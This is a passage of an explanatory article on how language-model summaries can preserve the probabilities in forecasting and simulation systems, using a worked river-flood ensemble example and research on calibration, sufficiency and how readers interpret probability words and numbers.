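# Keeping a Language Model's Verbal Summaries Faithful to an Underlying Probabilistic System

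## The parts of the problem and a worked example

A probabilistic system produces probabilities where a simpler tool would give a single answer. Examples include a weather forecast that a computer runs many times, a simulation, a model of a patient's risk, and a monitor that scores how unusual a sensor reading is. Most people who depend on such a system never look at its raw output, but read a text about it, called a verbal summary. Human experts used to write all of these summaries, and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now write some of them. A summary is faithful when it keeps the probabilities and the amount of doubt in the system's output, and adds nothing that the system did not produce.

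People want such texts because the underlying output is hard to take in. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) points out that no human forecaster can take in 50 forecasts at once. Mylne's *Probability forecasts* (2026) notes that sets of many forecasts carry more information than a single forecast but are harder to interpret and communicate. Simulations pose a similar problem. Giabbanelli and Agrawal's *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (2025) cites earlier fieldwork in which participants did not "want to look at a multitude of tables".

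### From system to decision

The system produces data, a language model turns the data into text, a reader forms a belief from the text, and somebody makes a decision. Information about the odds can be lost at each step.

A small weather service in Utah illustrates every part of the problem. In the Uinta Basin, emissions from oil and gas operations sometimes turn into harmful ozone when cold air sits over winter snow. Utah State University forecasts these episodes with a system named Clyfar, which takes 31 parallel weather forecasts, applies expert rules about snow, wind, pressure and sunlight, and rates how plausible each of four ozone levels is. Its output can also be converted into a probability, so if 22 of the 31 runs show elevated ozone, the chance is 71%. A text outlook then goes to about 200 email subscribers, including operators who can cut their emissions on days when elevated ozone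 is forecast. According to Utah State University's *Stakeholder Engagement Resources*, a human forecaster still writes that email. The university scheduled tests of AI-written summaries to start on 15 November 2026. Under that plan, the email remains the official copy while staff check whether the summaries are accurate.

In the simulation case, most of the readers are also language models. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) connected a land-use model to a group of language models that play lobbyists, an agricultural agency, an environmental agency, and a higher body that divides the budget between the two agencies. Only the "research supplier" can see the land-use data, and the other participants learn about the land from its reports. A user with knowledge of land-use policy first watched a language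 model play this part and was frustrated that its reports were too unclear to influence anything.

The medical case comes from an experiment by Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026). In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, they gave nine language models simulated risk estimates and asked them to pick words for each. In one scenario, the estimate was a patient's probability of cancer, and a doctor had to decide whether to start chemotherapy.

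Engineers can build a river monitor in the same way. One program predicts the water level at a gauge, a statistical detector flags readings that depart from the prediction, and a language model writes an explanation from the flags and weather data. Whoever reads the explanation has to decide whether the flagged readings justify a visit to the river.

Different readers also need different things from the same system. Giabbanelli and Agrawal give the example of a hospital layout simulation. Administrators want to know about staffing and throughput, while patients want to find their way around the building.

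### A river forecast with 50 runs

In this example, a river floods a town once the water passes 4.0 m. A forecasting service runs its river model 50 times for the coming days. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The *Forecaster User Guide* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explains that every member starts from slightly different initial data and so evolves a little differently. The variation among members indicates how predictable the atmosphere is.

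The town is invented, but the set-up is ordinary. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) describes how the European flood system EFAS feeds ECMWF's weather ensemble into a river model to produce 51 river forecasts. Its global counterpart, GloFAS, produces daily river forecasts for the next 30 days. *Towards Digital Twin in Flood Forecasting with Data Assimilation Satellite Earth Observations* (2025) plots the 50 ensemble members that GloFAS issued on each of four days during the floods of July 2021.

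In the town's forecast, 12 of the 50 members peak above 4.0 m. Their share, 12/50, is the system probability of a flood: 24%.

The 50 peak levels form a distribution, a description of which values are possible and how probable each is. People usually shorten a distribution to a central estimate and an interval. The central estimate here is the median, 3.1 m, with half of the members peaking lower and half higher. The 90% interval runs from 2.2 m to 4.6 m. It leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the peaks, so a peak outside it is still possible, and two or three members go above 4.6 m.

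A reader who needs to know the chance of a flood needs the 24% itself, because neither the median nor the interval gives it. The median is below 4.0 m, which shows only that at most half of the members pass that level. If all 50 members had peaked between 2.9 m and 3.3 m, the median could still be 3.1 m, but the system probability would be zero. The interval shows that levels above 4.0 m are well within the range of the forecast, but it doesn't give their probability.

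### How sure is the 24%?

The 24% is an estimate, and the 90% interval doesn't show how uncertain it is, because that interval describes the water level.

Part of the answer is plain sampling. If the 50 members count as independent draws, the standard error of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.06$$

or six percentage points. Another 50 runs of the same model could easily have given 18% or 30%.

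Cerda-Mardini and colleagues built this second layer into their test. Their simulated risk model produces 100 samples of a probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers set its shape. The mode *m* is the most probable value, and *k* works like the number of past observations behind the estimate. The standard parameters of the curve are α = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1. With *m* at 0.25 and *k* at 50, the standard deviation is about six percentage points, close to the flood forecast's. With *k* at 950, it is about 1.4 points. A summary that gives only "a 25% risk" in both cases omits this difference.

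More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct an unsuitable model. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual distinction between data uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness or noise, and model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best model and can usually be reduced with more training data. Suppose the river model was developed without any data on frozen ground. All thousand members of an ensemble would then have the same gap, and they could agree closely even if they were all wrong. Utah State University therefore distinguishes a 40% probability based on reliable data from a 40% guess about conditions missing from the model's data, and Clyfar reports ignorance as a separate quantity.

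### Faithfulness and calibration

Calibration is how closely probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. In the definition that Ulmer and colleagues use, a model's answers should be correct about 45 times in 100 when its confidence is 0.45. For the river, a flood should follow on about 24% of the occasions when the system gives 24%. A single flood can't show that the 24% was wrong, so checking calibration requires a long record.

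Faithfulness is how closely the text matches the system. Checking it requires no track record or outcome, so an editor can do it before the river level changes.

Suppose the town's records show that a flood followed half of the time when the system gave a chance of about 24%. A language model writes, "12 of 50 forecast runs put the river above the 4.0 m flood level, a chance of 24%. The median peak is 3.1 m and 90% of runs fall between 2.2 m and 4.6 m." The summary is faithful to the system and every figure in it is correct, but the town prepares for less than half of the risk that its records show.

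Real systems fail in this way. ECMWF describes how smoothing in AI weather models makes the members too similar, so the forecast probabilities no longer match reality. If every member in the flood example moved halfway towards the median, only runs that originally peaked above 4.9 m would still reach 4.0 m. About 5% of the runs exceed 4.6 m, so the system probability would drop from 24% to at most 5%, even though the river had not changed. In Utah, an early version of Clyfar mistakenly gave too much weight to snow on the high rim of the basin, where it has no effect on ozone near the ground, and the system produced some false alarms. A faithful summary would have repeated them. Careful writing cannot correct such a fault, but a summary can mention a known weakness of the system if the data supplied to the language model include it.

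Resemblance to human writing is a third property, easily mistaken for faithfulness because it is convenient to measure. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, worked with Amazon Web Services on a trial in which AI models drafted the Shipping Forecast, a terse bulletin for sailors. The better of two methods scored 62% for matching the exact words of human meteorologists, but that score doesn't measure how many of the differences were errors. Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) measured resemblance and faithfulness separately in *AFDBench*. They paired 7,732 forecast discussions by US National Weather Service staff with data from Google's WeatherNext 2 and trained a small language model to write such discussions. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 for fidelity to its input but reproduced only about 14% of the numbers in the human texts, mostly because the humans wrote about several days and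 the model received data for one six-hour step.

### How a language model writes the summary

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the instructions, the data and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software selects less probable tokens.

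The flood data strongly affect these probabilities. With "24%" in the input, "24" becomes a very probable continuation of "the chance of flooding is". But the model does not look the number up, and nothing in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the data. The model's training on human writing also affects the probabilities. People write about rivers mostly when there is trouble, so training probably makes the stock phrases of flood warnings more likely, even when 38 of 50 runs stay below flood level.

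Training makes a model's summaries fluent whether or not they preserve the figures, so fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT answered 67% of the questions incorrectly and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a fluent sentence can still contain a wrong number.

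### Six kinds of error

The ensemble sets the system probability at 24%. The stated probability is whatever the summary conveys, as a number or a word such as "unlikely". A gap between the two is the most obvious kind of failure.

| Error | Faulty sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "There is a 42% chance that the river will pass 4.0 m." | The system probability is 24%. |
| Wrong strength of wording | "The river is likely to pass flood level." | 38 of 50 runs stay below it. |
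| Lost spread | "The river will peak at 3.1 m." | The median has become a certainty. |
| Omitted outcome | "In most runs the river peaks between 2.2 m and 4.0 m." | True, but the flood is missing. |
| Invented cause | "Saturated ground has raised the chance of flooding to 24%." | The data hold water levels and nothing about the ground. |
| Drift | "When the flood comes, avoid the riverside road." | This closes a bulletin that began with "a 24% chance". |

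A fidelity check can seem thorough and still miss lost spread. Singh and colleagues include the ensemble's spread in the data they give the model, but their fidelity score covers only temperature, wind direction and air pressure. A discussion could therefore omit the spread and still get full marks.

Readers want explanations, which makes it tempting to invent causes. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that narratives about a simulation may contain causal relationships that the simulation does not, and *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) adds the risk of patterns where none exist. Singh and colleagues report what looks like an example, although they present it as a success. The model's input was a forecast for Louisville, Kentucky, at one moment. Its reasoning mentions a low-pressure area over the Ozarks, a highland region well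 to the west, and predicts that it will approach. That may have been good meteorology, but it can't have come from data about Louisville alone.

Drift occurs only when a text is long or is restated repeatedly. A model's earlier sentences become part of its input, so "a 24% chance of flooding" can become "the flood risk" and then "the flood", with each phrase only slightly different from the one before. The same can happen when a second model retells a summary or when a summary goes through a series of updates.

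Unlike the other errors, the omitted outcome leaves a faulty sentence that is true. Someone who checks the summary claim by claim against the ensemble will find nothing to correct. They will notice the missing flood only if they have a list, written beforehand, of what the summary must contain.

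## Deciding what the summary has to preserve

Somebody has to write that list, and it can't include everything. Readers could use the 50 peaks to answer many questions, such as how likely the river is to pass 3.5 m or whether the runs fall into two groups, but a short text can answer only a few. *MaxIM* (2026), a study of summaries under a length limit, shows that a fixed number of tokens can carry only a limited amount of information, so some loss is unavoidable when the limit is tight. For the river, though, the need for plain language restricts the summary more than the token count does. A string of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 830 bits, and 50 peaks to the nearest 10 cm need only about 250, but a code that compact would be useless to the town.

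A writer can check a summary's claims against the system, test how well the text predicts further output from the system, or look at what readers come to believe. Forecasters have long made a similar distinction. As the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) recounts in *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, Allan Murphy wrote in 1993 that a forecast could be good because it matches the forecaster's own judgement, matches the weather, or has value.

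### Matching each claim

The simplest criterion is the gap between the stated probability *s* and the system probability *p*:

$$\text{gap} = |s - p|$$

The gap is zero if the summary says "a 24% chance of flooding". If it uses a probability word such as "unlikely" instead, *s* depends on the reader, and someone who takes the word to mean 15% ends up 9 percentage points below the system's 24%.

The 15% is only an illustration, but such a gap can arise even when everyone uses the word correctly. On WMO's likelihood scale, "unlikely" covers 10% to 29%, which includes both the writer's 24% and the reader's 15%. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* (Gill, 2008) reproduces a looser scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where "unlikely" means anything below 33%. An editor who checks only that 24% falls within the permitted range will therefore miss the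 gap. When a language model writes "unlikely", readers will probably tend to infer a lower chance than the model assigns to the word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models with a benchmark from 20 studies of people, and most of the models assigned a higher number to "unlikely" than people do.

The same subtraction works for the median or the ends of the interval, but like any claim-by-claim check, it misses whatever the text leaves out.

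Such omissions can change decisions, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They had a language model shorten 300 sections from the quarterly reports of large US companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models judged each company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full section and once from the summary. The judgement differed between the two in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the full section. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements reverted, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. The readers were models, so the rates for human investors may differ.

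### Predicting a 51st run

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, propose a criterion that does count omissions. They wrote it for a language model's own spread of answers, but it works for a river too. Let *A* be the 50 peaks, *S* the summary, and *B* the peak of a 51st run that nobody has seen yet. The summary is ideal if

$$I(A;B) = I(S;B)$$

The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

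$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$$

Here *H*(*B*) is the uncertainty about the 51st peak before anyone sees the data, and *H*(*B* | *A*) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the 50 peaks. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An ideal summary lets its reader predict the 51st peak as well as the 50 peaks would. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that a summary does this exactly when *p*(*B* | *A*) = *p*(*B* | *S*), meaning that the reader of the summary and the reader of the data give the same probability to every possible result. Statisticians call this property predictive sufficiency.

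The criterion covers additions as well as omissions. In Kirchhof and colleagues' example, a model usually names Paris as the main city of France but sometimes names Toulouse or Marseille. A summary that mentions only Paris omits the other two cities, and one that says Orléans was once the capital adds a claim that none of the answers made.

Whether a flood summary is sufficient depends on *B*, what the reader wants to know about the 51st run. To estimate the chance that it will pass 4.0 m, the reader only needs to know that 12 of the 50 runs did. Predicting how high it will peak takes something close to the full list of peaks. Adding the median helps only partly. Half of the runs peak above 3.1 m and 24% above 4.0 m, so the chance of passing 3.5 m must lie between 24% and 50%, whereas the full list would give the exact share. Deciding what to preserve is therefore mostly a matter of choosing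 *B*.

A small calculation shows what a vague word can lose. Suppose the service only ever issues two forecasts, 24% and 10%, equally often, and treat both as exact. Before seeing the forecast, a reader should give a further run a 17% chance of flooding. The information in the forecast is

$$H(0.17) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.24) + H(0.10)\right] \approx 0.658 - 0.632 = 0.026 \text{ bits}$$

where *H*(0.17) is the uncertainty of an event with a 17% chance. If the summary reads "flooding is unlikely" both times, as WMO's scale allows, all of that information is gone.

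A summary can't be more useful than the data to a reader who makes full use of both. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) relies on a theorem by David Blackwell, which informally means that anything computed from a signal is no more useful for a decision than the signal itself. A summary can still help real readers because they rarely make full use of 50 numbers.

### Calibrating the reader

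Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define the quality of a text through the person who reads it. Somebody reads a text *z* and later faces a question *x*, such as "Will the river pass 4.0 m?" The reader function *f*(*x*, *z*) is the forecast that this person forms. For someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 15%, it gives 0.15. The language model that wrote the text is calibrated for this reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. For a yes-or-no question, this means

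$$\Pr(\text{flood} \mid f(x,z) = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta$$

When a reader infers a 15% chance of flooding, a flood should follow 15% of the time. Suppose this reader takes "unlikely" to mean 15%, but the model writes it only when a well-calibrated system gives 24%. Floods then follow 24% of the "unlikely" forecasts, so the model is miscalibrated for this reader. It would be calibrated for a hydrologist who knows that the service uses the word for about 24%. The same bulletin can therefore be calibrated for the professionals on its mailing list but not for other readers.

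Because this definition uses real outcomes, a faithful summary of a poorly calibrated system fails it. In the town whose records show floods after half of the 24% forecasts, a summary giving 24% is miscalibrated, while one giving 50% would pass even though the system never produced that number. To test faithfulness, an editor can replace the real outcome with a further run of the system. Across all the occasions when readers infer 24%, the further run should pass 4.0 m about 24% of the time.

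Band and colleagues also assume that the text doesn't affect the answer. That is safe for a river level but doubtful for ozone in Utah, because the ozone may never form if enough operators cut their emissions after reading the outlook. A good forecast will then look too high in the records.

### The flood barrier

Suppose the town can put up a temporary barrier for 20,000, which prevents 100,000 of damage if the flood comes. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, derive the rule for such cases. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L*ₐ the loss that acting prevents, *L*ᵤ the loss that happens anyway, and *P* the probability of a flood. It pays to act when

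$$C + P L_u < P (L_a + L_u), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad P > \frac{C}{L_a}$$

The unavoidable loss appears on both sides and cancels out. For this barrier the threshold is 20,000/100,000, or 20%.

At 24%, doing nothing costs 0.24 × 100,000 = 24,000 on average over many such forecasts. The barrier costs 20,000, so the town should put it up. A reader who infers 15% from "unlikely" expects doing nothing to cost 15,000 and leaves the barrier in storage. On average, that decision costs 4,000 more than putting up the barrier and 9,000 more than the reader expected.

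Calibration protects against both errors. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the two guarantees "no regrets" and "no surprises". If the forecasts are calibrated, no other way of acting on them does better on average than taking them at face value, and the loss the reader expects equals the average loss that follows. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Zhao, Kim and colleagues worked out how this applies to questions with several possible answers. Band and colleagues used that result to connect calibrated text with good decisions.

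The 20% threshold applies only to this town and this barrier. Gill describes a farmer who waits to spread fertiliser until the chance of rain reaches 80%, and an emergency agency that starts an evacuation at a 10% chance of destructive winds. A threshold also rises when the response works less well than planned. Verkade and Werner reduce the possible savings to allow for late forecasts and for residents who are away or don't respond. British government targets imply that about half of the savings remain. If the barrier prevented only half of the 100,000, the threshold would rise to 40%, and a 24% chance would no longer justify the cost.

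Richardson points out in *Predictability and economic value* that the rule applies only when people can express the consequences as numbers and the user cares only about the long-run average. A town that a single flood could bankrupt might sensibly act at a probability well below 20%.

The six-point sampling error also matters here, though less directly. If a town must decide now and cares only about average cost, it should act on the 24% estimate. But if it can wait for tomorrow's forecast, it has good reason to consider waiting, because the threshold is less than one standard error from that estimate.

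### Where the criteria disagree

The table compares four ways of writing up forecasts from the service that issues 24% and 10% equally often, assuming it is well calibrated. Each version is for a reader who takes numbers at face value, takes "unlikely" to mean 15%, and puts up the barrier when they think the probability is above 20%.

| Text for 24% / text for 10% | Largest gap | Sufficient for "flood or no flood"? | Reader calibrated? | Average cost per forecast |
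|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24%" / "10%" | 0 points | Yes | Yes | 15,000 |
| "17%" / "17%" | 7 points | No | Yes | 17,000 |
| "unlikely" / "unlikely" | 9 points | No | No | 17,000 |
| "39%" / "25%" | 15 points | Yes | No | 20,000 |

A reader who is always given a 17% chance of flooding is perfectly calibrated, because floods follow 17% of the time, but still leaves the barrier in storage on the days that call for it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, though not a very informative one. The "no regrets" guarantee still holds, because a rule that uses only the forecast can't distinguish between days with the same forecast. The 0.026 bits of lost information cost the town 2,000 per forecast. *MaxIM* proves that limiting the information lost also limits the damage to decisions,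 but what counts as small damage depends on the town's budget.

The inflated pair, "39%" and "25%", has the opposite problem. Anyone who knows that the writer adds 15 points can subtract them, so the text keeps all the information and counts as sufficient. An ordinary reader doesn't know this, so they pay for the barrier every time. The equation for sufficiency doesn't account for what ordinary readers know, although Kirchhof and colleagues' SelfReflect metric, which is based on it, partly compensates by having a language model read the summary.

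A proper scoring rule penalises both faults. It is a way to score forecasts under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Bröcker shows that the expected value of any strictly proper score, where lower is better, splits into three parts:

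$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability error}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often floods happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate risky days from safe ones, and reliability error measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies. The accurate pair gets a Brier score of 0.136. The constant 17% gets 0.141 because it has no resolution, and the inflated pair gets 0.159 because of its reliability error.

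A summary that serves one reader well can be useless to another. "The chance of flooding is above 20%" is enough for the barrier crew, but a shopkeeper who would move stock only above 30% can't act on it, since the true figure could be 24% or 90%. A farmer whose meadow floods at 3.5 m learns only that the chance there is also above 20%. Writers seldom know every reader's threshold, so it is safer to give the probability itself.

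### What the flood summary must contain

The forecasters and their main readers should agree on what the text must contain before anyone drafts it. An editor can then measure coverage, the share of the required contents that the text conveys. Lee and colleagues found that telling the model to keep the caveat or comparison that each point needed, at about the same length, reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

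Some useful items have to stay off the list because the data can't support them. Gill suggests comparing a forecast with the normal chance for the time of year, which would help the town a lot. But the ensemble doesn't contain the normal chance, and a language model that has to supply it may invent a figure. The comparison belongs on the list only if the service adds the normal chance to the input.

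For the river, the summary must contain:

1. **The chance of flooding:** 24%, or 12 of 50 runs, with the place and the period it covers. Gill warns that readers may otherwise not know whether a probability applies to a point, an area or a stretch of time.
2. **The central estimate:** a median peak of 3.1 m, described as the middle of the runs so that nobody takes it for a promise.
3. **The interval:** 2.2 m to 4.6 m, labelled as the range that holds 90% of the runs. People who plan for high water need the upper end most.
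4. **The flood level:** 4.0 m. It connects the other figures to actual damage, and it warns the farmer with the low meadow that the 24% is for a different level.
5. **The known limits of the ensemble:** with only 50 runs, the 24% has a sampling error of about six points. A level that no run reaches is still possible, and ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* suggests that such an event might deserve a probability of 1–2%. The summary should also name any weakness of the model that the input records, such as frozen ground.

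## Words, numbers or both, and what readers take from each

A summary can give the chance of flooding, the first item on the town's list, as a number ("a 24% chance"), a probability word ("unlikely") or both. Researchers have compared these forms since the 1960s, almost always using text written by people or simple programs. Their findings about readers probably apply to a language model's summaries too, although people may trust a machine's text more or less than an expert's.

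### Kent's scale for intelligence estimates

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

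In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed a scale with five terms: "almost certain" (87–99%), "probable" (63–87%), "chances about even" (40–60%), "probably not" (20–40%) and "almost certainly not" (2–12%). He treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" and wanted readers to take it as about one chance in four, close to the river's 24%. He dropped an earlier draft with 11 phrases because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions. He kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted to ban variants such as "serious possibility".

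Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that this gave language a false precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and that an exact meaning doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the word has one.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a number on each of 41 expressions. He found a consensus on only 16, meaning that at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Unlikely" was one of them, with 20% as the most common answer and about 80% of respondents between 10% and 30%. There was no consensus on "possibly" or on "serious possibility", which analysts placed anywhere from 25% to 95%.

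So a writer can choose words that professionals understand in roughly the same way. But even "unlikely" covered probabilities above and below the town's 20% threshold for putting up the flood barrier, though these professionals used such words every day.

### How the public reads the IPCC's scale

The best-studied scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its reports use seven phrases with fixed meanings and include a table that explains them. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers interpret the phrases as intended.

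The participants were 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended, and gave the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences, while another could open the IPCC's table whenever they liked. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each probability phrase. One saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower part of it.

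The table gives the IPCC's scale and the median answers for the four phrases that the researchers compared.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | | |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | | |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
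| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | | |

People interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. When the sentences gave no numerical range, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%. Adding ranges to the sentences reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped less.

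The 33% for "unlikely" probably overstates how people would read a plain sentence about a river. The researchers had altered all three test sentences that used the word, and two contained a double negative, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Readers who lost track of the negatives could have given the probability of the opposite event. Still, the result shows that readers can err in either direction. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 15% will always leave the barrier in storage, while someone who takes it to mean 33% will always put it up.

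The same general pattern appeared in a much larger replication. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, FERN's news report on the study, adding numbers raised the overall share of people who read the phrases as the IPCC does from 27% to 40%.

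### Fitting the scale to the reader

If readers don't adopt the official meanings, the scale could be redefined to match the meanings they already use. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), using answers from the American part of the survey. They used each person's lowest, best and highest values for a word to draw a curve, called a membership function, that shows how well each probability fits the word. They then averaged the curves for each word and put the boundary between neighbouring words where their averaged curves crossed. On the resulting scale, "unlikely" means 15–40%, and "very likely" starts at 75% rather than the official 90%.

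Ho and colleagues then checked the new scale against answers from Britain and Australia. Its ranges contained about 50% of the British answers and 45% of the Australian ones, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's scale, even though participants could consult the IPCC's table. Part of the gain comes from wider ranges, since a "very likely" that spans 25 points will contain more answers than one that spans 10. The new scale still missed at least half of the answers, although it was built from readers' own interpretations of the terms.

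Organisations have meanwhile kept issuing their own scales. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all intelligence organisations chose standard words for expressing probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq. The next table places the river service's two forecasts, 24% and 10%, on seven scales. Ho and colleagues list the US and British intelligence scales, which may have changed since.

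| Scale | Meaning of "unlikely" | Term for 24% | Term for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 20–40% | unlikely | almost certainly not |
| IPCC | below 33% | unlikely | unlikely |
| WMO | 10–29% | unlikely | unlikely |
| NATO | 10–40% | unlikely | unlikely |
| US National Intelligence Council | 20–45% | unlikely | very unlikely |
| UK Defence Intelligence | 15–20% | none | none |
| Ho and colleagues | 15–40% | unlikely | very unlikely |

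On the British scale, both forecasts fall into gaps between terms. A language model told to "use standard probability terms" could follow any of these scales, so the instructions should name one and include its ranges. Even then, on three of the seven scales, the town would get the same word for a day when it should put up the barrier and a day when it shouldn't.

### Does the word add anything to the number?

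Budescu and colleagues recommend pairing a word with a range, but their experiment had no group that saw numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin (2021) included such a group in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. They showed 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada NATO's scale, then a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("unlikely"), as a word with its range, or as the range alone ("a 10%–40% chance"). Participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

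Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of estimates fell inside NATO's range when the forecast used only a word. When the forecast gave the range, 69% did, whether or not it also included the word.

The group that saw only words did badly. Their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, and 37% of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both forms and 6% of those who saw only numbers. The wording of the forecast may partly explain this. It said that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and people who saw no other figure may have based their answer on the word "half". But the words-only group still did worse when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%.

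Adding a word to a number may make readers' estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" accompanied the number.

### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw readers' attention to different outcomes. "There is a small chance of flooding" makes readers think about the flood, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think about the river staying within its banks. Psychologists call this directionality. The first phrase is positive because it points to the event happening, and the second is negative. Juanchich (2020) explains that a negative phrase brings to mind reasons the event might not happen.

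Whether a probability is given in words or numbers can have a large effect on decisions. Juanchich (2024) reports that 91% of people would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of being effective, but only 58% would recommend one with "a 30–35% chance". Some of that gap may arise because people took "a possibility" to mean a higher chance than 30–35%. Ulmer and colleagues note that people use and understand "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. However, perceived probability can't explain a result in Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. People were more willing to recommend a treatment after a positive phrase than after a negative one, even though they attached a lower number to the positive phrase.

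Warnings work in a similar way. In an experiment where participants had to decide about an evacuation because of landslide risk, positive phrases led to safer decisions and more trust, according to Juanchich's 2024 slides. Dhami and Mandel report that false alarms also increased.

In the largest recent test, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought scientists agreed less about a low-probability outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". This misreading is separate from getting the number wrong. Even if all 50 river runs came from one undisputed model, a reader of "unlikely" might still think the forecasters disagreed. In an interview with Euronews (2025), Juanchich argued that calling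 a 20% chance of extreme sea level rise "unlikely" may also make people less willing to prepare for it.

Using "a small chance" for the flood would often cost the town more than using "unlikely", even though the previous paragraph seems to favour it. Suppose the summary uses the same phrase for 24% and for 10%, and the two forecasts are equally common. The average cost is 20,000 if "a small chance" makes the town put up the barrier every time, and 17,000 if "unlikely" makes it never do so. The positive phrase saves 4,000 on the days with a 24% chance but wastes 10,000 on the days with a 10% chance. If the barrier cost only 5,000, the positive phrase would be much better.

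Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. A writer who picks a phrase for its direction is therefore giving advice, usually without knowing what the reader stands to lose. Dhami and Mandel say that people read numbers as positive too, although a positive phrase still leads to more caution than the equivalent number.

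### The case for words

People learn words before numbers and find them easier to use. Forecasters strongly prefer words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. Many experts believe that readers who are bad at arithmetic can't use percentages.

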